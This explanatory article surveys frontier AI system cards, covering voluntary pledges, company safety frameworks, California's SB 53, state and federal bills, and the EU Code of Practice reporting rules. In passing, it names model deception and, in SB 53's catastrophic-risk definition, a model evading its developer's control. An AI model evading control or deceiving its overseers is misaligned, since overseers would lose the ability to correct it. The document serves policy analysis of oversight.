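# Publication deadlines and minimum content rules for frontier AI system cards

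## What system cards are and what companies promised to publish

A system card is an AI developer's report on what a model can do, how it was tested for danger and what safeguards surround it. Some companies use the older name, model card, for much the same document. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish these reports when they release their frontier models, the most capable models of the time. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required a report of this kind by release day. Before that, companies had only promised governments and the public that they would publish one, and those promises still influence what outsiders expect a card to contain.

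Companies have kept their promises unevenly. Some reports have come late or contained little, and developers released some models they labelled experimental without a report. People who want better rules disagree about what to fix. Some want a firm deadline and would leave the contents to the developer. Others want the report to reach a regulator before release, and others care most about content standards and outside review. Behind the disagreement is the practical question of whether a report can influence a company's decision to release a model or only describe a decision already made.

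### From model card to system card

The model card came out of research on bias. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and such errors tended to surface only once the systems were in use. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model attach a one- to two-page record. Most of the paper's nine authors worked at Google, and it appeared at a conference in January 2019.

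"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a template with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might change performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Above all, it calls for developers to break results down by group. An example card for a program that detects smiles in photographs shows a much higher false discovery rate for older men, meaning that the program was wrong unusually often when it labelled an older man as smiling. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden this. The cards are intended for a wide readership, from engineers choosing between models to policymakers and people affected by a model's output.

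Mitchell and colleagues designed cards to be released with a model after reviewers had concluded that using or releasing it would probably do more good than harm. They conceded that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards well enough to prevent misleading results, and suggested third-party audits as one of several complements.

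The format spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 model cards and found that having a card moderately raised a model's downloads.

Frontier developers needed broader reports. Error rates by age group may suit a smile detector, which does one task, but they cover little of what could go wrong with a general-purpose model that will write software or answer chemistry questions for whoever asks. Developers therefore added dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The word "system" fits this wider scope because users interact with a model together with its tools, filters and monitoring. OpenAI's April 2025 list of releases for which it had published safety findings included Operator and deep research, which are products built on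 models.

The developer's own staff still write the card. A full card now includes capability results, dangerous-capability evaluations, red-teaming, a description of safeguards, and a judgement on how close the model is to the danger levels in the company's policy. That judgement can be uncertain, and developers sometimes say so. Anthropic (2026) recounted that, in the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it had noted that it was becoming harder to rule out that the models had reached the threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

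### Stages of release and thresholds of danger

The phrase "publish at release" is imprecise because a model reaches people in stages. After training a model, the developer may use it internally, often well before any outsider sees it. A preview or experimental release opens the model to outside users but is labeled as unfinished. At general availability, the developer declares it a finished product. The model can pose risks before then, because outsiders can misuse a preview and a model used internally may have access to sensitive code and systems.

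Developers increasingly manage risk separately at each stage of a model's development and use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company confines models to sandboxed environments during research, and tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely during internal deployment. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). If that became the norm, developers would produce the first safety document long before a model's release.

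The company acts on its test results according to its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it looks for and how it responds when it finds them. The evaluation group METR counted twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, before Anthropic rewrote its own in 2026. The policies are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and the developer must add protections.

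OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, towards creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before deploying the model externally. Critical marks a new kind of danger. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help. At Critical, the duty to have safeguards starts during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further work until it has specified adequate ones.

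In *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company had started rewriting its safety framework a couple of weeks earlier, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Other developers set different thresholds. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July 8 has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and Google DeepMind (2025) added another set, tracked capability levels, in an April 2026 update to its announcement. Each of these companies decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation that the company's leadership can approve or reject, with oversight from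 a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

### Three pledges to governments

Companies made their main promises about reporting in three documents over ten months. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments. In October 2023, the G7 governments issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, voluntary guidance that any organisation can endorse. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including new signatories xAI, Mistral and China's Zhipu, agreed to a third set of commitments, whose text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

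| | White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Generative models more powerful overall than any then released | "The most advanced AI systems" | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced |
| What to report | Safety evaluations, significant limitations, societal risks, results of adversarial testing | Much the same, as examples, plus risks to human rights | Capabilities, limitations and proper uses; how the company carries out its safety framework |
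| Date | None | None | For the framework, the next summit in France; for reports on models, none |
| What companies may withhold | Dangerous-capability results that are not "responsible to publicly disclose" | No exception in the reporting item; a nearby item protects intellectual property | Details that would raise risk, or reveal sensitive commercial information, out of proportion to the benefit to society |

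The White House pledge has the narrowest scope. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien) notes that the commitments explicitly targeted frontier models. But a model is in scope only if it is "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, this means a company doesn't have to publish a report on a model slightly less powerful than a rival's latest, however dangerous it may be. The pledge also provides no measure of "overall more powerful", and it requires reports only for "significant" public releases. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card, which critics told Fortune (2025) broke the pledge. Google could hardly have argued that the model was out of scope, since it promoted it as its most capable yet.

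In the preamble, companies accept a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", which means testing them and publishing the results. The testing has to come before release, but nothing sets a deadline for publishing the results. A company that published six months after release could argue that it had kept its word, though this would be a narrow reading of a commitment meant to inform users.

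The exception for dangerous capabilities has a sensible motive, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker. But it covers the results readers most need to judge a release, and the company alone decides how to apply it. Fortune (2023) noted that the commitments lacked detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies intend the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force, but it is unclear whether a single state's law would count.

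The G7 governments asked for more in some respects. Organisations should publish "meaningful information" on all new significant releases, clear enough for users to interpret, and should keep the reports up to date. The reporting commitments in the other two documents do not mention updates, which matter for models that change after launch. The red-teaming results should bear on a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage", so the G7 evidently had testing before release in mind. But the list of contents opens with "for example", and the whole code applies "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks", which leaves organisations a lot of discretion. The OECD monitors how organisations apply the code through a questionnaire, also voluntary, that takes three to four hours to fill in.

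The Seoul commitments, unlike the others, included a deadline. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework by the French summit in February 2025. The deadline does not cover reports on individual models. These are mentioned only in the opening paragraphs, where the companies affirm public reporting of capabilities and limitations as one of several current best practices. The numbered commitment on transparency concerns how a company implements its framework as a whole, and a general account once a year might satisfy it. Companies should share more detailed information with "trusted actors", including their home governments, but only "as appropriate".

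Unlike the other two, the Seoul text links risk findings to release. Signatories commit to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds, so a test result can, on paper, stop a release. However, the company sets the thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate", and runs the assessment itself. The commitment to assess risks is also separate from any commitment to publish the assessment.

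### What companies promise in their own policies

The companies' own policies are more specific, and they change often.

Anthropic now publishes both system cards and Risk Reports. It wrote in its first Risk Report, in February 2026, that system cards are "published each time we release a model", which is a description of practice more than a commitment. The formal promises in Anthropic's current policy concern the Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from the company's models and appear every three to six months, regardless of the release schedule. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than earlier models. This second rule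 is unusual because it covers models that nobody outside the company can use, but the 30 days begin only when Anthropic itself makes that determination.

Anthropic may redact material for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, but it promises to acknowledge each redaction. It must arrange an outside review if a report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits so much that readers could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. It must also arrange one whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, requests it, though that review may stay private. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI welcomed the Risk Reports for adding transparency but pointed out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

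The wording of OpenAI's promise has loosened slightly. In April 2025 OpenAI undertook to keep publishing its Preparedness findings "with each frontier model release", which is about as close to a deadline as any of these companies came voluntarily. In May 2026 it introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new laws (OpenAI, 2026). Under that framework, the details appear in system cards "or in other reporting when a model launches", which keeps the timing but leaves the format open. The two policies also define severe harm differently. The 2025 framework covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas the 2026 framework, written for regulators, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A reader who learns that a model's risk is acceptable needs to know which definition OpenAI used.

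Google DeepMind says it puts the full results of its evaluations in safety reports and summaries in model cards. The publication of a model card therefore does not show that the full results are out. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version of the company's policy, criticizes the new governance section as thin and the framework for still depending on internal judgement.

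Meta and xAI have also published safety frameworks. Both signed the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised public transparency, with exceptions. Meta, unlike xAI, had also made the more detailed promise at the White House in 2023.

### What disclosure needs to be a check

A system card can be useful without affecting any release. Customers learn a model's limits from it, and researchers can compare one generation with the next. To act as a check on the release decision, so that what is in the report, or its absence, can delay, alter or stop the release, it has to meet four conditions:

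- The report arrives while the decision can still change.
- It contains claims that someone could test.
- Someone able to test them sees it.
- A bad or missing report has a consequence.

The main weakness of a public system card is its timing, because the documents that inform the deployment decision are usually internal. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards before advising leadership on whether to deploy, and the public sees the findings when the model ships. A developer that knows it must publish on release day may act more carefully beforehand. This is a serious argument for a fixed date, but it holds only if the developer expects somebody to read the card critically. When a model is first released as a preview, a card published at general availability comes late for those already using the model, even if the developer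 considers it early.

To test a company's claim that a model falls short of a threshold, a reader needs to know more than the score. The reader also needs to know what the test was, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, and what score would have changed the company's mind. The testers' effort, called elicitation, matters because a weak attempt can make a strong model look harmless. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a seriously misleading result was low, but an outsider who saw only the scores could not have checked this.

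Few people can do that work, and most of them lack access to the model and to the unpublished evidence. Companies have begun to give some of them access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, working on site in a secure environment. This kind of access meets the third condition but can still fail the first. Under the Anthropic policy, a Risk Report goes to the board after the chief executive and the scaling officer have approved it. Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of its going to the board and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board finishes its own.

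Several of these texts attach consequences to a bad finding, but only if the developer itself reaches it. OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model whose remaining risk it considers unacceptable, and the Seoul signatories made a similar commitment. None of the three pledges sets a penalty for failing to publish a report or requires the report before release. Among the companies' own rules, the closest thing to enforcement is the third-party review that Anthropic commissions about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. That review should reveal a skipped Risk Report, though possibly months after the model's release.

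## The case for a fixed date with contents left to developers

Some people see no need for a law to enforce the companies' promises. By the end of 2025, frontier developers' longest system cards ran well past a hundred pages and covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive behaviour, though no statute had required any of this. Developers also changed the contents as the models changed. A legislature that had fixed the required contents in 2023 would have had little reason to ask how a model behaves when it works unsupervised for hours, because models could not yet do that.

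The White House has taken a similar position. President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 that told the Office of Science and Technology Policy to recommend federal AI legislation. The legislation was to pre-empt, or override, state laws that conflicted with the administration's AI policy, according to *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, 2026). The recommendations of March 2026 would pre-empt state rules without creating a federal duty to publish anything. As in 2025, only developers' pledges, their own policies and their customers' expectations would hold them to publishing a system card.

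The long cards are better evidence about the companies that wrote them than about other developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) credits the major developers with making published safety frameworks an industry best practice, but it also finds that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, so the problem was not confined to small or careless firms. A company with no legal duty to report can also skip the report on the model whose results look worst, which is the report outsiders most need. Voluntary reporting also weakens the complaint about cost, since a company that already publishes a hundred pages loses little when a law requires a report.

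### Trust but verify

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He then asked a group of academics and policy experts for principles to guide state legislation. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), drew on empirical research, historical analysis and simulations, and based its principles on an ethos of "trust but verify". Lawmakers endorsed those principles in SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the signing statement described the bill as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

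The fullest defence of the approach came a year later in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report meant to guide the implementation of California's SB 53. It starts from what Ziosi and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. A government that legislates early may entrench rules that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies hold much of the expertise needed to choose well, so the state trusts them to design their own methods of managing risk, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those methods, and gives public bodies a role in verifying it. Officials can then use what they learn to write better rules. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) had already presented SB 53 as a model for transparency rules that generate evidence.

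Lawmakers can set a publication date without settling any scientific question, and anyone can check whether a report was on a company's website on the day the model came out. Specialists dispute whether a company ran the right biology test, and they may change their minds within a year. Anthropic has acknowledged that it could rule out that a model had reached its automated-research threshold only through increasingly subjective assessments, which is a reason to be cautious about writing a particular test into a statute.

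The deadline also gives companies a reason to start testing before release. A company that must summarise its risk assessment results on release day needs to have results by then. It could still test an early version of the model and release a later one, but if it released a model before starting to test, it would have to disclose that in the summary or lie.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst wary of regulation, supports a light law. He argues that a law which prescribes no methods suits a technology that moves this fast. He has also written a draft federal transparency statute. In its findings, he warns that a "proliferating patchwork" of state and local rules on how developers design, train, evaluate or release models would burden interstate commerce and fragment safety practices, and that startups and open-source developers would be hit hardest. Ball would let states keep their authority over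 how people use AI, along with general law such as consumer protection. He advised on the Carnegie report while at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and has since joined OpenAI, which has an interest in how much discretion developers keep.

The speed of AI development is a good reason for legislators not to write the tests, but a weaker reason for leaving them to the developer, because outsiders could set the tests and revise them as often as necessary. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI governance organisation Fathom, shares Ball's premise about the pace of AI but reaches a different conclusion. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of favourable reactions to a 2026 federal bill published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Freedman argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", and calls for a competitive market of independent verifiers.

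The case for California's approach also depends on what the state learns. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which favours the law's limited scope, says the law's real test is the value of the information in the reports. The statute does little to help the state learn from them. The Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, must review the safety incidents that developers report to it and, from January 2027, publish an anonymised summary every year. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to definitions such as "frontier model". But the statute does not assign any agency to read the release-day reports, compare them or ask developers to clarify them. Lawmakers declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but they standardised only the reports' publication date and headings.

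### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one. Deploying means letting anyone outside the company use, alter or copy the model, or build it into other software. The definition has no exception for previews, but it does exempt access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, so outside testers can start work before the report exists. It is less certain how much a model must change before it needs a new report. The largest developers have to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide.

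Every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to, must publish seven basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. A large frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its safety framework, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took under the framework. A system card containing all of this counts as the transparency report, so companies that already publish full cards don't need to write a second document.

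"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
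- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes bias, privacy and harm to individual users. The law therefore covers fewer risks than the 2023 White House pledge, which included societal risks. Lawmakers added a deadline, which the pledge lacked, and accepted a shorter list of contents in return. They encourage, but do not require, developers to match or exceed industry best practice.

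A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full text for five years, so that investigators can later compare it with the public version.

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Large frontier developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller companies that train a frontier model must also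 publish the seven facts, but they face no fine under that penalty clause if they don't.

### The shortest lawful report

A hypothetical developer with revenue above $500 million that wanted to disclose as little as the rules allow might publish the following report on a new model.

| What SB 53 asks for | The shortest entry |
|---|---|
| The developer's website | The address of its home page |
| A way for a person to contact the developer | An email address |
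| Release date | "March 1, 2027" |
| Supported languages | "English" |
| Kinds of output | "Text" |
| Intended uses | "General-purpose assistance" |
| General restrictions on use | "Users must follow our usage policy" |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | "We tested the model for the risks named in our framework" |
| Summary of the results | "The model reached no threshold" |
| Extent of third-party evaluators' involvement | "None" |
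| Summary of other steps under the framework | "Our safety officer reviewed the results and approved release" |

That is about forty words. A company below the revenue line could stop after the seventh row and never mention danger at all.

The Attorney General might object that a single sentence doesn't summarise anything. Lawmakers set no minimum length and did not define "summary", but they told courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which include giving the public timely and accurate information. A judge could therefore demand more than the table contains. It is unclear how much more, and a few similar sentences might satisfy the court without helping readers much.

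A reader learns from the forty words that the company claims to have tested the model and found it below its thresholds. Suppose the framework sets the cyberattack threshold at solving half of a set of hacking tasks. A model that solved 5% of them and a model that solved 48% would both get the entry "The model reached no threshold". If the testers allowed the stronger model only one attempt at each task, it might have reached the threshold with a few more, and the reader couldn't know that either. The entry also omits which tests the company ran, on which version of the model, with what tools, and how long before release. It would be the same even if two of the company's own scientists had disputed the result.

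The required contents also don't specifically include safeguards. A large developer has to summarise the steps it took under its framework, so a company that installed filters against biological misuse as its framework required would have to mention them in some form, but would not have to report how often they fail.

A developer can also avoid the redaction rule by writing less. If it blacks out a paragraph, it must acknowledge and explain the gap and keep the unredacted version, and a suspicious reader knows what to ask about. A developer that leaves the paragraph out from the start has none of these duties. The law therefore requires more of a developer that writes a detailed report and redacts some of it than of one that writes almost nothing.

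Companies may still publish more than forty words, because buyers, reporters and rivals' cards all push them towards longer documents. But those pressures existed before the law and belong to the case for voluntary reporting, while the law itself guarantees only the table.

### Holding companies to their own frameworks

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, raised this weakness soon after Newsom signed the bill. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), it acknowledges that the law lets experts and the public criticise what companies do, but objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement would have to start from media reports, whistleblowers' tips or the Attorney General's own suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's view that the bill "does a little, not enough".

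Defenders of SB 53 can answer that the transparency report is the smaller part of the law. A large developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and failing to follow it carries the same penalty as failing to publish a report. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's capability thresholds, the protections it applies when a model is dangerous, its use of third parties, and how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model. This makes voluntary commitments enforceable. For example, OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework not to release a model past a biological threshold without safeguards against misuse, so releasing one without them would break the law.

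Even the forty-word report can help with enforcement when it is read alongside such a framework. If the framework promises outside testing before every major release, a company that enters "None" for outside testing admits a violation. "The model reached no threshold" is a statement about catastrophic risk, and a company can be penalized for making it if it knows the statement is false. The report also gives a prosecutor a dated, public claim to check against the company's files.

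Someone inside the company can prompt that check. SB 53 bars the company from retaliating against employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law and report it to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give the person who raised a concern monthly updates. In the hacking example, an engineer who knew that the model had solved 52% of the tasks could use these channels to report it. This is a form of verification, but it depends on an employee being willing to come forward.

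The reply is only as strong as the framework it relies on, which the company writes itself. SB 53 lists the subjects the framework must cover but leaves the substance open. A company that set its thresholds high, or promised outside testing only "where appropriate", would have little to violate. Detailed promises carry more legal risk than vague ones, so a cautious legal department has a reason to prefer vague ones. Companies may also keep more than one document, as OpenAI does. Its Preparedness Framework is binding under SB 53 only to the extent that it is part of the framework OpenAI publishes to comply.

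Weak testing could also give a company a defense. If its testers did a poor job of bringing out a model's abilities but sincerely believed the low score, the company could defend "The model reached no threshold" as a reasonable statement made in good faith. The Attorney General would need to show that the belief was unreasonable or that the framework had promised a better test.

The reply is also weaker because a company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. As the text reads, the company could loosen a threshold, release a model under the looser rule the next day, and explain the change a month later. Until then, outsiders would be comparing the report with a framework the company no longer used.

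The objection that SB 53 checks nothing is overstated. A company that has made specific promises, and has at least one employee willing to report a breach, faces a legal constraint it did not face in 2025. That doesn't settle whether a maximum penalty of $1 million is enough to deter a breach. The law does little to constrain a company that promised little, and neither kind of company has to show the report to outsiders before the model is available.

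### New York, Illinois and Congress

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the text close to California's. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it requires a transparency report by the time of release and leaves the methods to developers.

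New York's law differs from California's mostly in its provisions outside the report. Developers in New York have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also sets up an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services. The office has its own staff, who could plausibly read the reports, and California has no equivalent.

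Illinois's bill, SB 315, also lets developers choose their methods but requires third-party audits of what they do. It is the only one of the three with that requirement, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In June, the firm expected Governor JB Pritzker to sign the bill soon, and by late July the congressional sponsors of a federal bill were listing it among the state "frontier-safety statutes" they meant to displace.

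Ball's worry about a patchwork of state laws becomes more pressing as more states take up AI legislation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU's AI Act and voluntary frameworks, finds that they broadly agree in outline but differ on key definitions and scope. According to Reason Foundation, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no computing threshold and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Such differences make it harder for a company to know which laws apply to it. They matter much less for a deadline set at release, because one system card published that day can meet it in both California and New York.

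Congress has debated how much state law to override and what to put in its place. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, and DLA Piper notes that "development" covered anything a developer did before deployment. The draft also included federal duties for frontier developers, which the White House had not proposed in March. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identified these duties as the most important provisions for many companies. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

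Seven weeks later the pair introduced a narrower version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They kept California's deadline word for word, "before, or concurrently with", and nearly all of its list of contents. Most of what they added addresses the complaint that nobody checks the report:

- A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and receive an unredacted copy of any report a developer redacts.
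- Large developers would pay for an independent audit each year of whether they had followed their frameworks, with a redacted version published.
- Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, and the penalty would apply to every frontier developer, whatever its size.
- The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction to enforce compliance.

Because the federal bill's penalty accrues daily, a report that arrives 30 days late could cost the developer $30 million. Under SB 53, the same delay is, on a natural reading, one violation, and costs at most $1 million. The federal bill is more lenient than SB 53 on false statements in the report, which it would punish only if the developer made them knowingly. It would also let a developer postpone publication for a confidential deployment on security grounds, provided the Under Secretary had the report by the time that deployment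 began.

In return, states would lose the power to impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws. Trahan's office reported that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute welcomed the bill but asked Congress not to pre-empt state laws until the federal replacements were ready. Large developers would have a year from enactment to publish a federal framework, and if the state laws lapsed sooner, no statute would require them to follow a framework in the meantime.

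So far the state laws stand. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was sent to two House committees on July 23 and lists no later action. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, but Congress has not passed a law that does. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws and has contested every federal attempt since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

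Following November's midterm elections, Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith and colleagues (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive, though they think the change in control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The FRONTIER Act will lapse with the current Congress, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

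## The case for reporting to a regulator before release

California, New York and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all chose the day of release as the reporting deadline. By then the developer has finished its main tests, its leadership has approved the model and its customers are about to get it. Someone who first reads the report that day can criticise the decision to release the model but can no longer inform it. The developer could still withdraw the model, but that would be more disruptive than delaying the release, because businesses may already have built products on it. If the developer has let people download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it cannot recall the copies.

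Supporters of reporting before release also argue that a regulator can see more than the public can. A public report has to leave out details that would help an attacker or a rival. A regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality can read those details, ask for the test transcripts and question the people who ran the tests.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's model cards and risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as a concession that a long report may still be incomplete. Sending the report to a regulator doesn't fully solve the problem, because the developer still writes it. But the developer can no longer cite secrecy to justify an omission, and the regulator can ask for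 what is missing.

### What goes into a Model Report

The European Union has the most detailed rules of this kind. Its AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can show that they meet those duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted the code, and signing it is voluntary. In August 2025 the European Commission's list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the Commission how it does so.

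Before releasing a model, a signatory must fully assess it by identifying the systemic risks, analysing each one and comparing the result with acceptance criteria in its own safety framework. These criteria are mostly tiers of capability that the company defines, and the tiers must be measurable. The company must also leave a safety margin, partly because tests may not bring out the model's full ability. If the risks are unacceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

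In the Model Report, a confidential report to the European AI Office, the company must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, describe how it decided to proceed, and say whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, a company might write that its justification depends on a filter that blocks nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. The AI Office would then know to monitor the filter, and if the filter later proved unreliable, the company could not easily argue that this made no difference.

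The report must also include the evidence behind the decision. The Code calls for every evaluation result relevant to the risks, along with the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any comparison with human performance. The company must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and supply more if the AI Office asks. It must describe its safeguards and their limitations, and include any available reports from outside evaluators. If it used no outside evaluators, it must explain why the Code allowed that.

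This is far more than SB 53 requires. The hypothetical developer whose model solved 48% of its hacking tasks would have to report that score, not just that the model had reached no threshold. It would also have to describe the tasks, disclose that its testers allowed only one attempt at each, and attach transcripts. An official with some technical training could then spot the weak testing.

The company must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems, and tell the AI Office about developments that change the risks more widely, such as a new architecture that makes training much cheaper. Few companies would publish this information voluntarily. The Code lets them keep it from the public, but the AI Office receives the report without redactions unless national security law requires them.

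### When the AI Office and the public see it

A signatory must write the Model Report before placing the model on the market, but it only has to give the AI Office access "by the time" it does so. It could therefore send hundreds of pages on the morning of the launch. The European rule gives the regulator a much better report than the Californian public gets, but it doesn't guarantee the regulator any time to read it before release.

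A signatory may also delay the report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company must send an interim report that gives its reasons for accepting the risk and describes any wider changes in the risk landscape. The AI Office would then have the company's argument for releasing the model, but might wait three weeks for the test results that support it.

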